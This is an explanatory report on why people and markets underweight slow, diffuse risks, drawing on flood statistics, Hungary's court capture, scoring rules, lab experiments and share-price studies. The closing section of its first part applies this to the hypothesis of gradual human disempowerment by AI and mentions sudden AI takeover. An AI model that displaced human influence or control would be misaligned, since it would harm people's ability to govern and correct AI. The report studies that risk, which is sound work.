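# How forecasters and markets judge slow, diffuse risks, and what this means for forecasts of AI disempowerment

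## Slow and diffuse risks, and how forecasts of them can be judged

A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, made before anyone knows whether it will happen. Insurers, governments and online platforms make forecasts openly, and investors make them implicitly whenever they agree on a price. Forecasts are easiest to check when the event has a date, such as an election or a football match. Some harms instead build up over years and involve many people, with no single day that marks their arrival. Researchers in economics, psychology and disaster planning have long suspected that people and markets give such harms too little weight.

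### A house and a court

Engineers describe the danger from a creek by its "100-year flood", meaning a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. On Boneyard Creek in Urbana, Illinois, that flood got bigger as the town grew. The US Geological Survey (USGS) poster *100-Year Flood* compares the creek's records from 1948–1963 with those from 1964–2007 and attributes the increase to urban development. A house just outside the 1% zone in 1960 could have been inside it forty years later, even if its owner had changed nothing.

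In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution, which required only a single two-thirds vote. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes how the government then changed the courts. It lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of the court presidencies because the most senior judges ran the lower courts. It also added judges to the Constitutional Court and gave that court more cases to hear, so critics could not tell whether they were watching a takeover or a helpful expansion. Capturing the Constitutional Court took three years. Elections continued throughout, and an outside observer would have seen nothing illegal.

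Both cases show slow onset. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time" and gives drought and sea-level rise as examples. It classes flash floods, like earthquakes, as sudden-onset disasters. The house is therefore a mixed case, because its exposure took decades to build but the water may arrive in one night. The case of the courts involved no comparable sudden event. *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes autocrats who weaken a democracy in small steps, each preparing the next.

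Diffuseness is separate from slowness. A risk is diffuse when its causes and losses are so scattered that no single party sees all of it or is responsible for all of it. Every new roof and car park upstream sends a little more rain into the creek, but no single builder is responsible for the flood. Hungary fits this definition less well, because the losses fell on millions of citizens but one government, following one plan, caused most of them.

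The timing of slow risks is also uncertain. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the "10-year flood" has come at intervals ranging from 4 to 28 years. Political decay is even harder to date. Scheppele thought it took a bit more than a decade for the pretence of democracy to disappear under leaders of this kind, and warned that such governments move at different speeds and end in different places. *The Anatomy of Backsliding* judged that Hungary had probably crossed into authoritarianism. In April 2026, after 16 years, Orbán lost an election by a landslide, and the winners are now using their own two-thirds majority to dismantle the system, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The damage to the courts was real, but a forecaster who had treated the end point as settled would have been wrong. Bermeo had already argued in *On Democratic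 Backsliding* that modern backsliding is easier to reverse than the older kind.

The three properties often but not always occur together. The timing of an earthquake is uncertain, but its onset is sudden. Population ageing is slow and diffuse, yet demographers can predict its timing fairly well because everyone who will be 70 in thirty years is already alive.

### How small yearly chances add up

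A slow risk often looks negligible in any one year. What matters to the owner of the house is the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one flood over the whole time they live there. If the yearly chance (the hazard rate) is *f* and the period is *T* years, then

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

With a 1% hazard rate, the house has a 99% chance of staying dry each year. Its chance of staying dry for thirty years in a row is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, the figure given in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

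The formula assumes that *f* stays put, and for the house by the creek it does not. If the yearly chance climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over the thirty years, each year needs its own term in the multiplication, and the cumulative risk comes to about 36%. A forecaster who measures the risk correctly on the day of purchase and never looks again will be ten percentage points too low. (People also make mistakes with the constant version, as later experiments show.)

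The formula also needs an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a flood reaching a house. "The courts lost their independence" becomes an event of this kind only once someone picks a threshold, for example a certain score on a democracy index. Much of the disagreement about slow risks is about where to set that threshold.

### Four things "discounting" can mean

People who say that a risk is "discounted" may mean any of four things, and only three of them are mistakes about the future.

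The homeowner may care less about later harm. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $103 next year has a preference that a forecaster has no grounds to correct. Economists use the term "discount rate" for the yearly percentage by which a person gives less weight to later gains and losses.

Or the homeowner may put the chance of a flood during the mortgage at 5% when the evidence supports 26%.

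A market can also price the risk too low even if most people estimate the probability correctly, because a house goes to the highest bidder, who may be the person least worried about flooding. Any study that infers beliefs from prices also has to separate buyers' estimates of the risk from their discount rates, since both affect the price. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If two buyers both estimate that risk correctly, one with a 3% discount rate should take about $19,600 off the price for thirty years of risk, while one with a 7% rate should take off about $12,400. A researcher who sees only the $12,400 reduction cannot tell whether the buyer has a 7% discount rate, or has a 3% rate and believes the yearly chance is about 0.6%.

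Finally, the homeowner may never think about flooding at all, and so never estimate the risk. *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* reports that officials often give slow hazards little attention while the effects build up, sometimes until they can't be reversed. Institutions can prompt people to consider a risk. FEMA's *What's Your Flood Risk?* explains that buyers with a government-backed mortgage in a high-risk zone must buy flood insurance, so they at least learn that the zone exists, but the rule doesn't alert owners just outside it.

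Underweighting covers the last three: giving a risk less probability, price or attention than the available evidence supports.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers have good tools for judging probabilities if the outcome eventually becomes known. The simplest is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. But calibration alone isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every house in a county the county's average flood rate will be well calibrated but won't know which houses are in danger.

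Scoring rules grade a forecast by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, though some authors and platforms use versions in which higher is better. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe.

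Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that houses will flood over thirty years, and the true chance for each house is 26%. One says 26%, one says 1% and one says 0.01%.

| Forecast | Brier if flooded | Brier if dry | Brier on average | Log if flooded | Log if dry | Log on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.548 | 0.068 | 0.192 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.255 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
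| 0.01% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.260 | 9.21 | 0.00 | 2.39 |

Both rules rank the forecasters correctly, but they differ in how heavily they penalize being nearly certain and wrong. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so if a flood comes, a forecast of 0.01% is penalized barely more than a forecast of 1%. The log penalty has no upper limit. Each time the forecaster divides the probability by ten, the penalty for a flood rises by another 2.3 points, and at a forecast of zero it is infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

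The difference matters a lot for slow risks because their yearly probabilities are small. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a forecaster who says 1% on one-year questions will average a Brier score of 0.0099, while one who always says zero will average 0.0100. A tournament would have to be very long to distinguish the two forecasters by their scores.

The Brier score can even rate a forecast that ignores a risk above one that overstates it. Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of zero and 1 in 4 for an event with a 1 in 10 chance. The zero forecast scores better on average because it is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. Jewson calls the zero forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens fairly often, and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score entirely.

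*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score weighs absolute differences between probabilities, while the log score weighs relative ones. It suggests that the log score may suit an alarm system in which overconfidence can lead to deaths. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But under the log score, a single surprise can outweigh a long record of good forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm, and its *Scores FAQ* warns users that the gains and losses are lopsided. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.01 points if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong.

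### The benchmark problem

All of this scoring presupposes an outcome. If the harm has not happened yet, what shows that a forecast was too low?

Years without a disaster are weak evidence of how likely one is. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 90% chance of staying dry for ten years, and a house with twice the risk has an 82% chance. Ten dry years therefore do little to show which risk a house has. A single flood wouldn't be conclusive either, because an unlikely event can happen even when its probability was estimated correctly.

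One way to judge such forecasts is to wait and score many old ones against later outcomes. This requires no theory about what the right forecast would have been, but someone must still be able to check the forecasts. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for a track record of predictions made at least ten years ahead and found the results rather discouraging. Some old predictions were precise enough to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, which left unclear what would count as reliable. Even precise predictions could be hard to check because data were missing. For one about the number of Americans aged 14 and over, the two available sources disagreed, and one of them started at age 15. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities.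 There was also seldom a simple baseline, such as continuing the recent trend, so a high success rate might only have meant that the questions were easy.

Researchers who cannot wait for the outcome compare the forecast with a scientific model. If a flood model gives a house a 26% chance of flooding and buyers behave as if it were 5%, the buyers seem to be underweighting the risk. But this comparison is only as reliable as the model, which may itself be wrong. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS estimates the 100-year flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% range from 36,600 to 56,400, a difference of more than two feet in river level. On the Cedar River in Iowa, an estimate based on the first twenty years of records is quite different from one based on the whole century.

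Researchers can also look for error without knowing the true risk, by comparing how investors respond to slow and sudden news. Suppose two companies receive bad news of the same total size, one in a single announcement and the other in forty small pieces. If investors mark down the first company's shares at once and the second's only months later, they may have underweighted the small pieces or overreacted to the single announcement. To tell which, researchers have to look at what the share prices do afterwards.

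### Why AI disempowerment looks like a risk of this type

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that, unlike the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover, this requires no abrupt jump in capabilities and no coordinated grab for power. Experts dispute how likely this outcome is and whether the proposed mechanisms would work.

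In theory, AI disempowerment has all three properties. The loss would build up in small steps, through separate decisions by firms, governments and consumers, each with its own reasons for handing a task to a machine. It also has no set date. As with the elections in Hungary, things might look healthy on the surface. Kulveit and colleagues expect that strong economic growth could mask the shift.

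The benchmark problem is worse for AI disempowerment than for floods or courts. Hungarian voters eventually reversed course, and researchers can study the whole episode. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment would be effectively irreversible. If they are right, forecasters who waited for the outcome would learn it too late to use it. Their definition of disempowered humans, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", is also vague, and would be about as hard to settle as the 1964 prediction of reliable weather forecasts. Household wealth would be a poor substitute because, in their milder scenario, people stay rich while losing influence. Labour's share of US economic output, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, is much easier to track, but it covers only the economic part of the claim.

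## Experiments on how people judge gradual change and accumulating risk

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the risk, so people's judgments can be checked against a known answer. If a psychologist tells participants that a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is about 26%. Such experiments have found large, consistent mistakes. Most lead people to underestimate a slow risk, but one well-studied mistake can also lead them to see a change that has not happened.

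### Adding up yearly risks

Few people work out the compounding formula in their heads. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes the shortcuts people use instead. Some people average, so they judge a risk of 1% a year to be 1% over thirty years too. Others add the yearly risks and get 30%. Others anchor on the first period they consider. They might correctly put the risk over ten years at about 10%, then raise it only to 13% for thirty.

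Averaging and anchoring give answers that are too low, while adding gives answers that are too high. If the yearly chance is 1%, the right answer over thirty years is 26%. Averaging gives 1%, which is too low by a factor of 26, and adding gives 30%, which is only four percentage points too high. Adding is much less accurate for larger risks. A 5% yearly chance adds up to an impossible 150% over thirty years, when the right answer is 79%.

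Tetlock and colleagues attribute anchoring to how people think about causes. Someone who decides that a government is aggressive is judging its character, and that judgment stays the same however many years the question covers. They may then put the risk at 50% over the next five years and only 60% over the next twenty-five. With a constant hazard rate, 50% over five years implies 97% over twenty-five. But a forecaster may reasonably give the lower figure if they expect the danger to pass, so it helps to fix the yearly chance in an experiment.

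Tetlock and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate cumulative risk well replicated, but not everyone shares it. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked people about flood risks, and the answers fell into two clusters. One group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and the other moderately overestimated it, as one would expect if some people averaged the risks and others added them. Underestimating the risk also led people to make riskier choices about insurance.

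### Straightening growth curves

Many harms grow by a percentage of their current size, so each increase is bigger than the last. People tend to project this growth as if it were much closer to a straight line. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) calls this exponential growth bias.

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria measured how people judge exponential growth by asking them to continue growing series. When a quantity grew as e^(bx), where *b* is the growth rate and *x* is time, people's answers roughly followed e^(βbx). According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2, meaning that people used less than a fifth of the true exponent. As the title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

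Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a more recent test with 227 Swiss students outside science and engineering. In one question, the students had to estimate how many people a disease would have infected after thirty days if a country started with 974 cases and the number grew by 26% a day.

| Method | Calculation | Cases after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Correct growth | 974 × 1.26^30 | about 999,000 |
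| Straight line | 974 × (1 + 30 × 0.26) | about 8,600 |
| One fifth of the exponent | 974 × 1.26^6 | about 3,900 |
| Median student | intuition | 15,000 |

The median student's guess was a little above a straight-line projection but still less than 2% of the right answer. Nine in ten students who saw the question in this form guessed too low. (Others saw a doubling time instead of a growth rate and did better, a result discussed later with the corrections.) Knowing about the bias was not enough to remove it. The experiment took place in March 2020, when newspapers were full of warnings about exponential growth, and 83% of the students who saw growth rates thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

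Students also underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 infections, but their estimates were even lower than their own answers about the two growth rates implied. People who treat exponential growth as linear will therefore underestimate both the danger and the benefit of acting early.

The size of the error depends on how much compounding takes place. At 9% a day, the median guess was 5,000 against a true figure of about 12,900, a much smaller error. Many slow risks grow more slowly still. A harm that grows by 2% a year rises by 81% in thirty years, compared with 60% in a straight-line projection. The gap becomes serious over a century, when the harm multiplies by more than seven but a straight-line projection only triples it.

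People who treat exponential growth as linear can also overestimate its early values. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports an experiment in which people guessed the number of known coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The bias therefore affects how people judge past growth as well as how they predict future growth.

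Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. People also judge falling curves much better than rising ones, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. The tendency to underestimate exponential growth does not apply to a slow risk that worsens by a steady amount each year.

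Evidence from household finances suggests that the bias matters outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, then the interest rate this implied. A total of $1,200 looks like 20% interest, but the annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes less each month. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. An unmeasured trait could still explain part of this correlation. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected forty years of savings to grow in a straight line, and so grossly underestimated the final balance.

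### Detecting a change from noisy evidence

The Swiss students knew how fast the disease was growing, but forecasters often have to decide from patchy evidence whether anything has changed. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, using a game with coloured balls.

A computer draws balls from a bin that holds mostly red ones. Before each draw, there is some chance that it switches permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Players see only the balls, and after each one they state the probability that the switch has happened.

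Massey and Wu varied how likely a switch was and how much each ball revealed. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% in the most stable setting to 20% in the least stable. The mix of colours in each bin ranged from 60% of one and 40% of the other, which made the bins nearly alike, to 90% and 10%, which made a single blue ball strong evidence. Players knew these numbers, so they had enough information to calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

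Suppose the first two balls are blue. The table shows the chance of each possible history multiplied by the chance that that history would produce two blue balls.

| What happened | Stable and noisy (5% switch chance, 60/40 bins) | Less stable and clear (10% switch chance, 90/10 bins) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0810 |
| Switch between the balls | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081 |
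| No switch | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 |
| Probability of a switch | 0.0294 / 0.1738 = 17% | 0.0891 / 0.0972 = 92% |

After seeing the same two balls, a player should be fairly doubtful in one game and nearly certain in the other. A player who says 60% both times overreacts in the first game and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people attend to the signal but pay too little attention to the system that produced it.

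In Massey and Wu's first experiment, 40 University of Chicago students played under twelve combinations of settings and earned more for accurate answers. They adjusted to the settings, but far too little. According to the weights the researchers fitted to their answers, the students treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as if it were about 10%. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations, most strongly where switches were most common and the balls most informative.

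Overreaction appeared more clearly when 50 students had to predict the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, they did so when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average, but in the most unstable and clear setting they waited until it reached 90%.

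Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities can raise their last answer a little at a time, while people who predict red or blue must switch from one to the other. This may matter for forecasting platforms, which usually ask for probabilities.

Random errors can produce a similar pattern. If the right answer is close to 100%, nearly every error will be an underestimate and look like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore ran another experiment, with 32 students, in which the right final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, and they still found the pattern.

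These results are evidence against the idea that people generally underweight slow risks. Players tended to overreact when conditions were stable and the evidence was ambiguous, so someone who follows a stable institution through ambiguous news may see decay that isn't there. Underreaction should be worst where change is common and the evidence is good.

Practice helps only a little. The original players had faced new settings each time, so they might not have had the chance to learn. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) had 240 students play twenty rounds each, keeping each student's settings the same and giving feedback after every round. The students still underreacted more, or overreacted less, where switches were more likely or the balls clearer. This held in 43 of 48 comparisons between settings, and in 40 of 48 in the last four rounds. Students earned $11.05 on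 average, compared with $12.95 for perfect calculation and $8.00 for answering 50% every time.

Players did most of their learning in games with clear signals. Li and colleagues found that people improved more when a strategy that worked in one round also tended to work in the others. In some noisy games, the best response to one sequence of balls would have lost money on the next, so players could easily learn the wrong lesson from experience.

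The urn changes all at once, whereas slow-onset risks build gradually. Li and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a 2011 experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen in which participants forecast a continuously changing series and also showed system neglect. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* extends the research to pricing decisions, which depend on people's attitudes to risk as well as their probability estimates.

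### Shifting baselines

Players in the urn game always know that the computer started with the red bin, but people who live through a slow change may forget how things started. If they come to regard recent conditions as normal, they will compare each new change with those conditions instead of the original ones.

Vision researchers have found that viewers miss a large change to a picture if it happens gradually enough. These changes are harmless and take only seconds. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for a similar effect over years in what Americans wrote about the weather on Twitter. According to UC Davis, they used 2.18 billion posts with known locations, written between March 2014 and November 2016.

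People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year. When the same temperatures came back year after year, people posted about them less often, and within a few years they no longer found them remarkable.

This could hide a long trend. Suppose a town warms by 0.03°C a year and its residents compare each year with the average of the previous five. Each year will seem only about 0.09°C warmer than normal, even after the town has warmed by 1.5°C over fifty years. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation using climate models and their own estimate of how fast the baseline moves. They found that temperatures would hardly stand out from that moving baseline at any point this century, despite large absolute increases.

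The residents may still suffer from the heat. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures made people just as negative even after they had stopped remarking on the weather, which suggests that they had not adapted to it.

The study is good evidence about what people pay attention to, but weaker evidence about how they judge probability. Someone who no longer posts about a warm March may still know that the climate is warming and give a sensible forecast if asked. Twitter users are also not representative of the public.

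### From students to professional forecasters

Most participants in the controlled experiments were students, and some worked under conditions unlike those of professional work. Schonger and Sele asked theirs to use intuition alone, without calculators, and paid them the same whatever they answered. An analyst with a spreadsheet would get the disease question right in a minute. Purely arithmetic errors should therefore matter less among professionals, at least once they have written down a yearly risk or a growth rate. Stango and Zinman's findings offer some support for this, since the households with the most bias also gained the most from financial advice.

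Education seems to correct people's intuitive errors about exponential growth less than using a spreadsheet does. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias appears even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Professionals may still rely on intuition when deciding whether to model a slow risk.

System neglect is harder to correct by calculation. Massey and Wu's students knew exactly how often the bins switched and how informative each ball was. A forecaster studying the decline of a country's courts has to estimate both, usually from a handful of disputed cases. Professionals have more experience than students, but Li and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory tends to be late and ambiguous, whereas their players received immediate and clear feedback. Feedback on a slow risk may take decades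 to arrive.

Experiments on individuals also don't show what happens when people trade with each other or pool their forecasts. Errors in opposite directions, like those of people who average and people who add, can partly cancel out in a group. In a market, a few investors who compound correctly and have enough money to move the price could bring it closer to the right level, even if most people would compound incorrectly.

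## Share prices and news that arrives slowly

Investors lose money when they overlook a risk. If most of them neglect a slow risk, a few who notice it could profit by betting against the rest until the price reflects the risk. Whether they do so depends partly on how long they can wait.

### The cost of being right too early

Economists call this kind of trade arbitrage. The trader buys what is too cheap and sells what is too expensive until the gap closes. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that arbitrage is usually risky and needs a lot of capital, whereas the textbook version has no risk and needs no capital. They also argue that specialists managing other people's money do most of it. The specialists' clients don't understand the trades, so they judge a manager by recent results. If a mispricing gets worse, the manager loses money and clients withdraw, even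 though the trade now offers a bigger profit.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $60 but sell for $100 because most investors are ignoring a slow risk. A fund with $100 million sells 500,000 shares short, meaning it borrows them, sells them for $50 million and must buy them back later. The price rises by 8% a year for five years. In the sixth year the risk becomes obvious and the price drops to $60. The table leaves out fees and interest.

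| End of year | Share price | Cost of buying back | Fund's capital if clients stay | Fund's capital if clients withdraw $1 for each $1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108 | $54.0m | $96.0m | $92.0m |
| 2 | $117 | $58.3m | $91.7m | $83.4m |
| 3 | $126 | $63.0m | $87.0m | $74.0m |
| 4 | $136 | $68.0m | $82.0m | $64.0m |
| 5 | $147 | $73.5m | $76.5m | $53.1m |

If the clients stay, the fund ends the sixth year with a profit of $20 million, or about 3% a year, which is a poor reward for spotting a share that cost two-thirds more than it was worth. If the clients withdraw, by the end of year four the fund's capital is less than the cost of buying back the shares. A cautious lender that wants the capital to be at least as large as the bet would make the fund start closing the bet then, two years too early. If the fund closed all of it, it would lose $18 million even though its forecast was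 correct.

In Shleifer and Vishny's own numerical example, an asset worth $1 sells for 90 cents because other traders are pessimistic. If the funds could top up their capital, deeper pessimism would lower the price to 80 cents. But clients withdraw money, so the price falls to 76 cents, and the funds sell some of their holdings when they are cheapest. Shleifer and Vishny think something similar happened to bank shares in 1990–1991. Many funds bought as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money when prices kept falling, and had to sell before the recovery.

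Short evaluation periods discourage managers from even starting such trades. Shares that look cheap relative to company accounts had historically beaten the market in only about 60% of single years, Shleifer and Vishny report, though much more reliably over five years. A manager whose reputation depends on the next year or two may avoid them anyway. Some funds forbid withdrawals for one to three years, but such rules are uncommon because clients fear getting stuck with a bad manager. (Long-dated contracts on prediction markets tie up money in a similar way.)

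A share price can therefore fail to reflect a slow risk even if some professionals have estimated it correctly. But this only explains how such mispricing could last, and researchers still have to find out whether it exists.

### Demand that births reveal in advance

Researchers can measure how far ahead investors look by checking when share prices respond to public news about the distant future. DellaVigna and Pollet did this with births in *Demographics and Industry Returns*. If unusually many babies are born in 2004, demand for school buses will rise in 2010. Investors who look far enough ahead will push up the shares of bus makers in 2004, while those who look only five years ahead will do so in 2005. If investors overreact, the shares will rise too far in 2004 and then do badly.

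DellaVigna and Pollet first forecast the number of Americans of each age, using only data available at the time. They then used household surveys to estimate how much people of different ages spend on each product, and combined the two to forecast demand in 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. Their main tests cover 1974–2003 and use the 20 industries, such as toys and bicycles, whose demand depended most on demographics in each year.

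Demand growth expected five to ten years ahead predicted returns, but growth expected over the next five years did not. In the main test, each extra percentage point of yearly demand growth in the later period went with a return 8.9 percentage points higher in the coming year, after adjusting for market-wide movements.

To find how far ahead investors looked, DellaVigna and Pollet repeated the test for each future year separately. Demand four to eight years ahead predicted returns, most strongly at seven years. They infer that investors had already priced in demand less than four years away and had not yet considered demand more than eight years away, and that prices moved as investors began to notice demand in between. This fits with professional analysts' earnings forecasts, which stopped at five years.

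The timing also helps to separate neglect from impatience. Investors with a high discount rate would pay less for distant profits, but a constant discount rate wouldn't make a share outperform once those profits were about seven years away. Short evaluation periods might, because a manager who knows about the births but can't wait ten years has good reason to buy the shares only when other investors are about to notice.

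A portfolio built on these forecasts beat standard benchmarks by about 6% a year. The gain was over 8% in industries dominated by a few firms and close to zero in more competitive ones. This difference makes sense because new competitors can reduce the extra profit from rising demand.

There were only a few big swings in the birth rate during these decades, so the estimates are imprecise. Allowing for differences between industries and between years reduces the main effect to 6.9 points, which is only marginally significant. Over the full period from 1939, the portfolio's gain falls to 4% a year and could be due to chance. DellaVigna and Pollet also can't rule out that the higher returns were compensation for some risk they did not measure. They found no effect in industries that serve the elderly, whose numbers grew too evenly for a good test. A good test there would have been useful, because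 steady ageing resembles a slow-onset risk more closely than a baby boom does.

Investors neglected good news as well as bad. This is evidence that they look only a limited distance ahead, rather than being too optimistic.

### The same news in small pieces

Another way to look for neglect is to compare gradual news with sudden news of the same total size. *Frog in the Pan* (Da, Gurun and Warachka, 2014) did this with US share prices from 1927 to 2007. The title refers to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

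They measured how gradually news arrived by counting the days on which a share rose or fell:

ID = sign of the past year's return × (share of days down − share of days up)

A low score means the news arrived gradually. Suppose two shares both lost 30% in a year. The first fell on 56% of days and rose on 44%, so its score is −0.12. The second fell on 46% of days and rose slightly on 54%, so its score is +0.08. It still lost 30% because a few of its falls were very large.

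Da and colleagues sorted shares into fifths by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and then split each fifth into groups by this score. They measured each group's average return over the next six months.

| How the past year's news arrived | Best past performers | Worst past performers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most gradually | 9.56% | 3.62% | 5.94% |
| Most suddenly | 7.53% | 9.60% | −2.07% |

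Shares that have done well tend to keep doing well for a while, a pattern called momentum. Here it appeared after gradual news but not after sudden news. About three-quarters of the gap between the two rows comes from the worst performers, which recovered well after a sudden fall but continued to lag after a gradual one.

Overreaction to sudden bad news could explain part of this gap, since the shares that crashed did so well afterwards. But it would not explain why momentum after gradual news lasted for eight months and did not later reverse, as it should have if investors had overreacted to that news. Da and colleagues conclude that investors underreact to gradual news. The gap also appears in the data from 1980 onwards, where momentum was 9.10% after gradual news and 2.36% after sudden news.

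Investors' attention seems to be part of the cause. Sudden news came with more press coverage and more trading, and momentum was weaker among shares that got more coverage. Professional analysts also made larger forecasting errors after gradual news. The score is calculated from prices rather than from the news itself, but a version based on analysts' forecast revisions gave similar results.

This seems to conflict with the urn experiments, in which Massey and Wu's players tended to overreact to weak evidence in stable conditions. One possible explanation is that the players had to look at and respond to every ball, while investors can ignore small pieces of news, and may do so when there are thousands of companies to follow.

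Investors may also miss gradual news about one company that matters for another. *A frog in every pan* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2022) studied firms with economic links. When news about one firm arrived suddenly, the linked firm's share price adjusted quickly, but investors underreacted when the same amount of news arrived gradually. This held for many kinds of link. The study is some of the closest evidence on diffuse risks, where someone also has to connect events in different places.

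Timescale is the main limit on applying these results to slow risks. In Da and colleagues' study, the news built up over a year and the market caught up within eight months. A risk that builds up over thirty years could be easier to miss, but there is also far more time to notice it.

### Drought trends and food companies

Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate risks and market efficiency*, studied a risk that develops over decades. Climate change is making some countries more prone to drought, which hurts companies that grow or process food. Public drought records go back to the early 1900s, so investors could have looked up the trend.

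Hong and colleagues estimated the long-run trend in each of 31 countries' Palmer Drought Severity Index, a standard measure that combines temperature and soil moisture. Using only data available up to each year, they sorted the countries into fifths by this trend and followed the countries' food companies from 1985 to 2014.

The trend predicted profits. Over the next three years, food companies' profits as a share of assets fell by 0.46 percentage points in the countries with the worst trends and rose by 0.61 points in those with the best. If investors had taken this into account, share prices would already have reflected the trend, and it should not have predicted returns. But food shares earned 0.33% a month above the risk-free rate in the worst group and 0.89% in the best, a gap of about 7% a year.

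The rankings barely changed over time, and Hong and colleagues got similar results when they fixed the rankings at the end of 1984. They found no significant gap in other industries, which makes it less likely that countries with worsening droughts simply had weaker stock markets overall. In an earlier version (Hong, Li and Xu, 2018), they used prolonged drought instead of the long-run trend and found a gap of 9.2% a year. The gap was larger in countries that had seen few droughts before the 1980s, as one would expect if investors neglect risks they haven't experienced.

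But the statistical evidence is thin. The 7% gap is barely statistically significant (t = 2.03), and each fifth contains only about six countries. Wang raised the small sample size in slides on *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*, and noted that the drought index ignores snow and ice. Hong and colleagues say they want to be modest about the result, and warn that trading in these mostly small companies would be expensive.

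If droughts after 1985 were worse than a sensible forecaster would have expected, food shares in the affected countries would have done badly even with investors paying full attention. A single thirty-year history makes it hard to tell whether investors neglected the risk of drought or were unlucky.

### Whether the patterns lasted

A real pattern in share prices may shrink after publication because investors can trade on it, while a fluke should vanish in new data. The small-pieces result has passed the hardest test of the three. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *What Explains Momentum?*, compared the leading explanations of momentum in 22 developed markets outside the United States and 27 emerging ones, using measures proposed by earlier researchers. Da and colleagues' measure consistently performed best. Momentum did not reverse in the long run in those markets either. Because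 the study covers new countries rather than only new years, it is better evidence that the pattern is real than that it survived publication.

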